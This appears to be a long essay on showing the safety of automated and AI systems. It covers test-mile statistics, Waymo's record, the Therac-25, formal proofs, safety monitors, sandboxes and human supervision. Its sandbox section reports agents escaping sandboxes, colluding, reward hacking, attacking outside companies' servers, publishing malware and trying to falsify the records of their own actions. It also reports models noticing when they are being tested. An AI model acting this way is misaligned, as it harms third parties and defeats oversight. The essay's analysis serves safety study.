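*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from RAND's study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance, and they would have to do it without a death. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

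The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. This is a fair point, since deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it only changes the required distance to 291 million miles. The confidence level matters much more. At 50% confidence, the blog calculates that 67 million miles would be enough.

Proving that a car is better than human drivers takes longer than proving that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to prove a 20% improvement. In one billion miles, a 20% improvement would mean about nine deaths instead of about eleven, a difference that could easily be luck. In the RAND study, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

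Engineers can get more miles through simulation. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that ran about 6,000 episodes with the planning software of Autoware Universe, a driving system. The software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as the average human driver. Relatively few miles are needed to detect a driver this bad, but showing that a driver is good requires many more simulated miles and reason to think that the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. The simulator in this test gave the software the exact positions of surrounding objects, so the results exclude any crashes that would be caused by failing to see something.

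### What driverless cars have demonstrated

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just short of RAND's figure. Much of its driving software consists of learned models, so this record is the best evidence so far that people can come to trust a learned machine in a dangerous job.

*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and died after another car hit him. Nothing in this account suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but RAND's calculation counts deaths regardless of who causes them. One death in 271.3 million miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.75 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven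 far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same driving distance provides far more evidence about them. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
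|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

In the first row, Waymo had about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Luck could not plausibly explain the difference. Even if Waymo's true average over this distance were as high as 7.8 crashes, it would still be less than a seventh of the human number. The Waymo count may be slightly low, because the company lists a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time.

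These are Waymo's own figures, but others can check them because the crashes come from reports the company must file with the federal government. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives its main results as 85% fewer serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The improvement has held steady as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison that found 80% fewer crashes with injuries over 7.1 million miles.

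The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. They could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

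Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics say comparing new cars full of sensors with the average car on the road mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims partly address this criticism. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with driver-assistance systems. Newer cars evidently explain little of the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is less independent than the IIHS study.

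All this is strong evidence about injuries on city streets in a few warm American cities. The figures for human drivers exclude freeways, and the cities get hardly any snow. The cars can also ask people at a remote centre for advice, so the safety record reflects the work of both. Infobae reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that unusual cases can get too little weight in overall safety figures. Two such cases came to light in November 2026.

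On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its taxis drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo had stopped its freeway service in May over similar incidents, recalled its cars to change the software, and started again in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Its engineers had evidently expected the new software to work, but it didn't. Two days before the ban, federal regulators had opened an inquiry into another change, which was supposed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had finished installing that change, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school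 bus safety violations*, though Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, and the three taxis on Route 101 show that they may not be. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, we learn little about how the next driver will do, but all Waymo cars run much the same software and may make the same mistake in the same place. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions another example, in which the robotaxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average over hundreds of millions of miles and still fail in many places at once when something unusual happens.

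Almost all of Waymo's evidence also came after release. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, when it had to rely mainly on simulations and on test drives with a person at the wheel. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The later record suggests Waymo was right to be confident, at least about injuries on city streets. But it could only find out by letting the cars drive, which is acceptable when a failure hurts a few people at most. To be 95% confident that a system causes a disaster less than once in a million uses, engineers would need three million uses without a disaster, and they can't collect those in advance.

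Tests may also be an unfair sample of an AI model's behavior because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Such a model may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the difference.

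### The Therac-25

A machine's good record can also mislead people after engineers change the machine. The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

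To produce X-rays, the machine fired a beam of electrons at a metal target. This beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and if it came on while the target was out of the way, it went straight into the patient. The earlier Therac-20 had interlocks, devices that physically kept the beam off when the settings did not match. The manufacturer, AECL, left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Some of that software came from the older machines, which hospitals had used for years without such accidents.

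In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, mistakenly typed "x" for X-rays and changed it to "e" for electrons within eight seconds. The program was still setting the machine's magnets and did not register the change. The patient received at least 16,000 rads in under a second instead of the 180 his doctors had prescribed, and died five months later.

The clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over the previous two years. By the rule of three, 500 treatments without an accident would show only that the accident rate was below 0.6%, which is far too high for a machine that can kill. The earlier treatments also weren't a fair sample of later ones, because the fault appeared only when an operator typed quickly and so became more likely as the operators gained practice.

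After news of the fault spread, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for it in his Therac-20 and found it. His students had sometimes entered odd combinations of settings, and the machine had blown a fuse. Nobody had worried about this, because the interlocks had kept the beam off. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and the interlocks together, but AECL had treated it as evidence about the software alone. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

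A separate fault caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The program used a counter to indicate whether it still had to check the position of certain parts, and zero meant that no check was necessary. The counter could only go up to 255 before returning to zero, and an operator who pressed a key just as it did so bypassed the check. A tester could have pressed the key hundreds of times and seen nothing wrong.

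### Whether proof is possible

A proof would have caught the Yakima fault, because it would have had to cover all 256 values of the counter. But some researchers argue that the most capable machines cannot be proved safe. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues try to show that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether running it would harm people.

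They build on Alan Turing's proof, published in 1936, that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Somebody could then write a second program that runs H on itself and does the opposite of H's output, running for ever if the output is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". Either output would be wrong, so H cannot exist.

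The argument about harm then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any calculation T with an input I. The calculation is harmless in itself, but nobody knows whether it will ever stop.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, once T has stopped, does something harmful.
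4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm could solve the problem that Turing proved unsolvable. Harm therefore cannot exist.

The argument is valid, but it rules out only a checker that works on all possible programs. An engineer only has to check the program that is about to be released, and can design it to be easy to check. For example, a program that only adds up ten numbers will clearly stop. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory recommends in *The Power of 10* (2006) that every loop in safety-critical software have a fixed upper limit, so that a tool can prove that the loop ends.

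A checker may also answer "don't know". If engineers release only the programs it can prove harmless, they will reject some harmless programs, but they won't release a harmful one. Neither Turing's result nor the one about harm rules out such a checker.

Alfonseca's side can reasonably answer that a very capable AI agent would not stay within a program that people had chosen for its simplicity. Today's agents already write and run new code as part of their work, so checking an agent means checking any code it may write. Its builders could require all this code to pass the cautious checker too, but the agent could then do much less than its competitors. Whether the builders would accept that is more a commercial question than a mathematical one.

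Engineers have proved useful properties of real software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took roughly twenty person-years. It assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly.

Proof is possible for learned models as well, if they are small. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues studied neural networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, a network will always advise a strong right turn. Today's largest models have many billions of adjustable numbers, far too many for this method.

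Specifying exactly what to prove may be a bigger difficulty than the size of the network. The inputs to the aircraft networks were distances, angles and speeds, so the researchers could define exactly what "near and approaching from the left" meant. Nobody can write a formula that picks out every camera image of a child about to run into the road, so nobody can state precisely what a proof about those images should show.

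### Safety monitors

Engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by adding a safety monitor, a simple, checked component that overrides a machine's complex controller when it nears a dangerous state. They then don't need to prove anything about the complex controller. Lui Sha described a version of this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), in which the complex controller does the work and a simpler one that engineers understand well takes over if necessary.

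Suppose a learned model drives a car at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. The brakes slow the car at a rate a, and they take a time t to start working. The car covers a distance of vt before the brakes act and v²/2a while they bring it to a halt. The monitor leaves the model alone as long as

d > v²/2a + vt

and applies the brakes fully as soon as this stops being true. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with brakes that slow the car by 6 metres per second every second and a delay of half a second, the car needs 33.3 + 10 = 43.3 metres.

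Because the formula contains nothing about the model, the guarantee holds even if the model does something its designers never imagined, and they can retrain it without redoing the proof. Engineers use similar reasoning to set the distances that some industrial robots keep from people. The interlocks on the Therac-20 likewise kept the strong beam off patients without anyone having to find the errors in the software.

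Writing out the proof also reveals hidden assumptions. The formula above assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the half-second delay. If the model is accelerating the car by 3 metres per second every second during that delay, the car will need 48.9 metres to stop, and a monitor that waits until 43.3 metres will brake too late to avoid the obstacle. On a wet road, where the brakes may be only half as effective, even a car at constant speed needs nearly 77 metres. Engineers can design the monitor for the worst case, but the car will then leave large gaps in traffic and brake more often than its passengers would like. Hard braking is also dangerous if another car is close behind.

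This kind of monitor works only if people can specify the danger and a sensor can detect it. Distance to an obstacle meets both conditions well, although the proof doesn't help if the sensor misses the obstacle. The closed lane on Route 101 is harder because a construction zone can contain a long stretch of empty road, and a monitor that only measured distance could let a car drive into it. To keep the car out, the monitor would have to recognise cones, signs and a police officer's gestures. That requires a learned model, which brings back the problem the monitor was meant to solve.

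AI agents that work with text and code have the same difficulty to a greater degree. A short program can monitor an agent and stop it from spending more than $100 or deleting certain files. No such program exists for detecting whether the agent is giving its user misleading advice, so a person or another model has to monitor for that.

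## Confinement within a boundary

Engineers who cannot predict everything a machine will do can still confine it to a space where its mistakes hurt nobody. Confinement assumes that the machine can do no harm outside that space. Like a safety monitor, a fence works whether or not anybody understands the machine, and factories have relied on fences for decades.

### Fences, gates and padlocks

A typical industrial robot stands in a cell, a fenced area slightly larger than the arm can reach. Most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings, as Murashov et al. note, so the arm makes the same swing whether or not somebody is in the way. The gate in the fence has an interlock. Opening the gate breaks an electrical circuit and cuts power to the motors. Closing it does not restart them until somebody presses a reset button outside the cell, from a spot where they can see that the cell is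 empty. Where parts pass in and out all day, a light curtain often replaces the gate, using a row of light beams that stops the robot when a person breaks one.

For repairs, factories use a stricter procedure called lockout. Before entering the cell, each worker locks the main power switch in the "off" position with a personal padlock and keeps the key, so nobody can restore the power until the last worker has come out. The workers must also release any energy stored in, for example, compressed air or a raised arm that could drop.

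The safety record is good. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of deaths at work and found 41 that involved robots, fewer than two a year. The number hardly changed, staying at seven to nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while the number of robots installed annually worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. American factories had roughly a quarter of a million industrial robots by 2017, and nine people died in the last five years, which is well under one death a year per 100,000 robots.

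The number of robots has gone on rising. IFR, the International Federation of Robotics, counted a record 5 million in factories worldwide in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. (Layne's deaths are all American, so dividing them by the world total would make robots look far safer than they are.)

Layne probably missed some deaths, because the search looked for words such as "robot" in short accident descriptions, and a witness may have written "machine" instead. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* says that a standard way of classifying robot injuries would make such cases easier to find. Counting only deaths also leaves out nonfatal injuries, which are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries that employers reported to the federal safety regulator, calls for guards that detect individual hands and limbs and for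 measures to prevent finger amputations.

In most of the fatal accidents, the person had approached the robot. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved robots that stayed in one place, and 24 happened during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, it was usually a small job such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Locking out a robot takes minutes and clearing a jam may take seconds, which helps explain why people skip the lockout. In 1984 a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the arm struck and killed him. Another worker had climbed onto a robot to look for tools when the moulding machine started its next cycle.

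Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, presented their case as the first publicly documented robot death in the United States. Layne dates the first death to 1979, when an arm that fetched parts struck a worker at a car plant. The robot kept working, and nobody found the victim for half an hour. The fence had no effect on what the robot did. Fences protect people who stay outside them, and a welding arm is easy to contain because it never tries to get out.

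### Working without a fence

A fence takes up floor space and keeps people from working alongside the robot. If engineers remove it, the robot must keep its own distance from people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers this method, called speed-and-separation monitoring. Sensors track the nearest person, and the robot must slow down or stop early enough to be at rest before the two can touch.

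The calculation is like the one for a car's stopping distance, except that the person moves too. Let the person approach at speed v, let the robot move towards the person at speed w, and let the system take a time r to react and a further time s to stop the robot. The minimum separation is

D = v(r + s) + wr + b + e

where b is the distance the robot covers while braking, and e allows for sensor errors and for a hand that reaches forward before the sensors register it.

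People are usually assumed to walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to stop, a person walks 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres towards it in that time. If the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, it covers 0.1 metres before it reacts and another 0.2 metres while it brakes steadily. Adding 0.2 metres for e gives a total of 1.3 metres.

People can come closer if the robot works more slowly. At a quarter of the speed, and with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds, the same calculation gives about 0.56 metres. A robot that often has people nearby will therefore spend much of the day at low speed, a slowdown that a fence does not impose. The calculation also depends on a guess about how fast people move. Somebody who runs at 4 metres per second covers 2 metres in half a second, and will reach the robot while it is still moving. A steel fence works however fast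 a person runs, keeps working during a power cut, and has no sensor that can fail.

Some builders avoid the problem by making robots too slow and weak to do much damage. Brad Porter's company Cobot makes wheeled robots that push carts at walking speed. "We're not trying to crush watermelons or anything," Porter said in a report Mint carried in mid-2026. This approach suits moving carts in hospitals, but a robot that lifts engine blocks has to be strong.

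Humanoid robots are the most ambitious attempt to do without a fence, but so far they have often worked behind one. According to Mint, robots made by Agility, an Oregon company, were working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory in mid-2026. Makers of humanoids said they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt by one, but that is limited evidence of safety while the robots are kept apart from people. Fort Robotics and Nvidia are among the companies building systems that would replace the cage with cameras and software that recognise people and their poses. Unlike a light curtain, such a system can tell a worker from a pallet, but its safety depends on a learned model recognising people correctly.

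### A program its author could not recall

Digital boundaries have a longer history of failure. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program onto the early internet. He meant it to show how poor computers' security was by copying itself quietly from one to another. To avoid overloading a computer, the program checked whether a copy was already running there and normally quit if it found one. Administrators could have blocked it by faking the signal that a copy was present, so Morris made it keep running anyway one time in seven.

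The program added a copy of itself to already infected computers one time in seven, which was far too often. If each copy tries seven infected computers an hour, it leaves one extra copy behind on average, so the number of copies doubles every hour even when there are no new computers left to infect. Computers across the United States slowed to a standstill. A rough estimate at the time was 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet.

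Morris had given himself no way to recall the program. He contacted a friend at Harvard, Andrew Sudduth, who sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm and keep it from returning. But the worm had clogged the network, and the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and stopped it within days, so the incident falls well short of a loss of control as the 2026 safety report uses the term. Still, the worm was a short program that could not learn, and Morris understood every line of it but had misjudged one number.

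### The sandbox

Developers now test AI agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers in which an agent can run code without affecting anything outside. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson explained why this kind of isolation is hard to achieve. He used the term "confinement problem" for the problem of preventing a program from passing information to anyone except the person using it. Lampson pointed out that even when two programs cannot exchange messages, they can still communicate if one can change something the other can observe, even how busy the computer is.

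A sandbox also needs openings, just as a robot cell needs a gate. An agent that writes software has to install other people's software first. The agents in OpenAI's test environment were supposed to have no internet access themselves, so they got this software through an internal package store, which fetched it from the internet for them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They did so during a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. Two reports dated 26 August describe the break-in. OpenAI wrote one, and two researchers from METR and a third from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, wrote the other.

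The trouble began more than two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in the package store asking other agents for a file it could not get. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security monitor raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

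On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out the package store. OpenAI then revoked their credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents got back onto the internet by a different route and set up a new message board.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, all meant to work separately, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring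 raised an alarm on 19 July. By then, agents also had administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

Most of this activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the activity largely to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they had read that the scoring software would also check how they got the answers, so they looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

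OpenAI's version of the scorer did no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed, so the attack gained them nothing. It was reward hacking, as in METR's earlier studies, but on a much larger scale and against another company's servers.

One agent read the board, called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning and left without joining in. Another hesitated because the task did not extend to Hugging Face, but went ahead when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

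OpenAI has since moved this kind of work into more isolated sandboxes and redesigned its network so that one compromised service should not by itself give access to the internet. It requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also trains models to stop and report when a task is impossible.

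### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. In September it reported that it had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

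The four incidents happened in exercises from the same outside testing company, Irregular. In its instructions, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out.

| Model | Boundary | Real systems it entered | Whether it stopped |
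|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Tested sandbox with unknown flaws | Hugging Face and one other service | Some agents refused to take part |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Connection left open | A company with the same name as the fictional target | No, in any of four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Connection left open | A security company's systems | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Connection left open | One company's web application | Yes, once it recognised the target as real |
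| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Connection left open | Outside organisations | Tried to abandon the task first, but could not |

Mythos 5 did the most to reach its goal. It published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing such a package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026.

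Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, observed that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's systems would ever have caught it. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed, to have the model try to escape under close supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved. Limits on the model must be written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact, which may turn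 out to be false. A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model strays.

### Whether better boundaries would have held

People who are confident about confinement can argue that these boundaries were just bad ones, and Anthropic's cases support them well. Somebody left a connection open, the models used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. When Anthropic reviewed recent tests run inside its own sandbox software, it found misconfigurations but no case in which a model broke through the boundary to reach off-limits resources outside.

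Much of the OpenAI case also fits this reading, in which the fault lies with how people ran the system rather than with the system itself. The company ran the test without the safeguards that protect its public products or the monitors it already used elsewhere. It later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. With the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests fell by a factor of more than 100. People also had two warnings, having seen the problem in May and again in June.

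The other reading is that a boundary fails because a capable agent keeps searching it for gaps. The best evidence for this comes from 5 to 8 July, when OpenAI's engineers found and closed one hole, and agents got through another within about a day of the tests restarting. OpenAI had tested this sandbox, and even the company that made the package store did not know about some of the flaws the agents used. On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes.

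Numbers make the search much more effective. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sandbox has a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting any particular agent out. One agent will almost certainly stay inside. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so the chance that at least one would escape is lower than if their attempts were independent. But an agent that got out could tell the others how, which the Morris worm could not do. Testing the sandbox beforehand helps less than one would hope, because by the rule of three, testers would need to see 30,000 escape attempts all fail to show with 95% confidence that the risk per attempt was no more than 1 in 10,000.

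Anthropic has partly moved towards the second reading. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access. By September it had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the target was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by the same model in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, so misconfiguration cannot explain that case.

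These cases also provide some evidence on whether layers of safeguards fail together. At OpenAI, obedience, confinement and supervision all failed in the same week, but supervision failed mainly because people had not switched the monitors on, which is a shared cause, though a human one. Anthropic's finding is more worrying. One of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. OpenAI's agents deliberately targeted the same weakness by researching how to alter the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained a falsified step, though always on a small scale.

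Newer models behave better, but still not nearly well enough to go without confinement. In a replica of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took similar actions about 30% of the time.

The first reading is right that every one of these gaps had an ordinary repair. But the OpenAI case shows that engineers can no longer count on finding the gaps before the system does. Designers of a robot cell don't face this problem, because a welding arm doesn't look for ways out. Engineers could address it by cutting every connection except the link to the model itself, as Anthropic now recommends for security tests. They can't do that for an agent hired to book travel or repair a website, because it needs internet access and a password to do the job. Its confinement then depends mostly on what the agent is willing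 to do and who is watching.

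## Human supervision

When engineers can't seal a boundary, much depends on whoever is watching the machine. The fourth premise in the case for confidence is that this person will notice trouble, understand it and step in soon enough. This is a claim about time, and it holds only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time to act starts at the first visible sign of trouble. It includes the time the machine takes to respond, such as the seconds a car needs to stop after somebody presses the brake.

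Nobody can judge whether a supervisor is good enough without knowing how quickly the machine can do harm. Suppose a factory oven starts to overheat and will catch fire in 20 minutes. Its operator takes two minutes to notice the gauge, three to work out what is wrong and one to shut off the gas, which leaves 14 minutes to spare. If a more powerful oven catches fire in five minutes, the same operator is a minute too late. This is a simple example of Wiener's worry about slow human action.

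Average response times can also be misleading. Suppose a supervisor has ten seconds to prevent harm. They respond in four seconds nine times out of ten, but take 30 seconds the tenth time because they were looking elsewhere. The average is 6.6 seconds, which is within the limit, but the supervisor fails in one emergency out of ten.

Engineers can help supervisors intervene before a machine causes harm. Alarms and training help people respond faster, while slowing the machine down, or making it stop when it meets something unfamiliar, gives them more time.

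### The ironies of automation

Designers often automate a process because they think people are unreliable. But they automate only the parts they know how to, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary set of tasks, including handling emergencies that nobody foresaw. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement gives people the hardest work while taking away what they need to do it well.

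People who supervise an automated system first lose the skill of controlling it themselves. An experienced operator can move a chemical plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the plant swings back and forth around the target. Since these skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may handle it like a beginner. The expert will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

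An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing lately. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has to take over quickly from a computer has no time for this and must make decisions with very little information.

Operators' attention is also unreliable. Citing experiments from the 1940s, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down readings at regular intervals, but people can do this without taking in the numbers. Automatic controls can also make a growing fault harder to notice, because they compensate for it until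 they no longer can.

Bainbridge's most serious objection is that even a supervisor who never tires has "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people, no person can check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought inadequate for the job.

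Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues revisited her list in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012), using case studies from three fields to look for the ironies that persist.

Automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if the supervisor gets worse at catching failures. Suppose a machine fails ten times in 10,000 hours and its supervisor catches nine of the failures, so one gets through. Engineers then make the machine ten times as reliable, and the supervisor, who now has little to do, catches only half the failures. On average, half a failure now gets through in the same period. Even if the supervisor caught nothing, only one would get through, the same as before. Bainbridge's argument is a good reason not to count on the supervisor as a second, independent layer of safety, but it gives little reason to return to manual control unless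 the remaining failures are much worse than the ones the engineers removed.

### Noticing: the Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and an interior camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

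| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman, classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will continue along the next lane | Looking down, though the woman is now in plain view |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object, plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, suppresses braking for one second | About to look up |
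| 0.2 | Sounds an alert, begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Begins to steer |

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car had come out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. A driver who looked at a phone for five seconds could miss that entire period.

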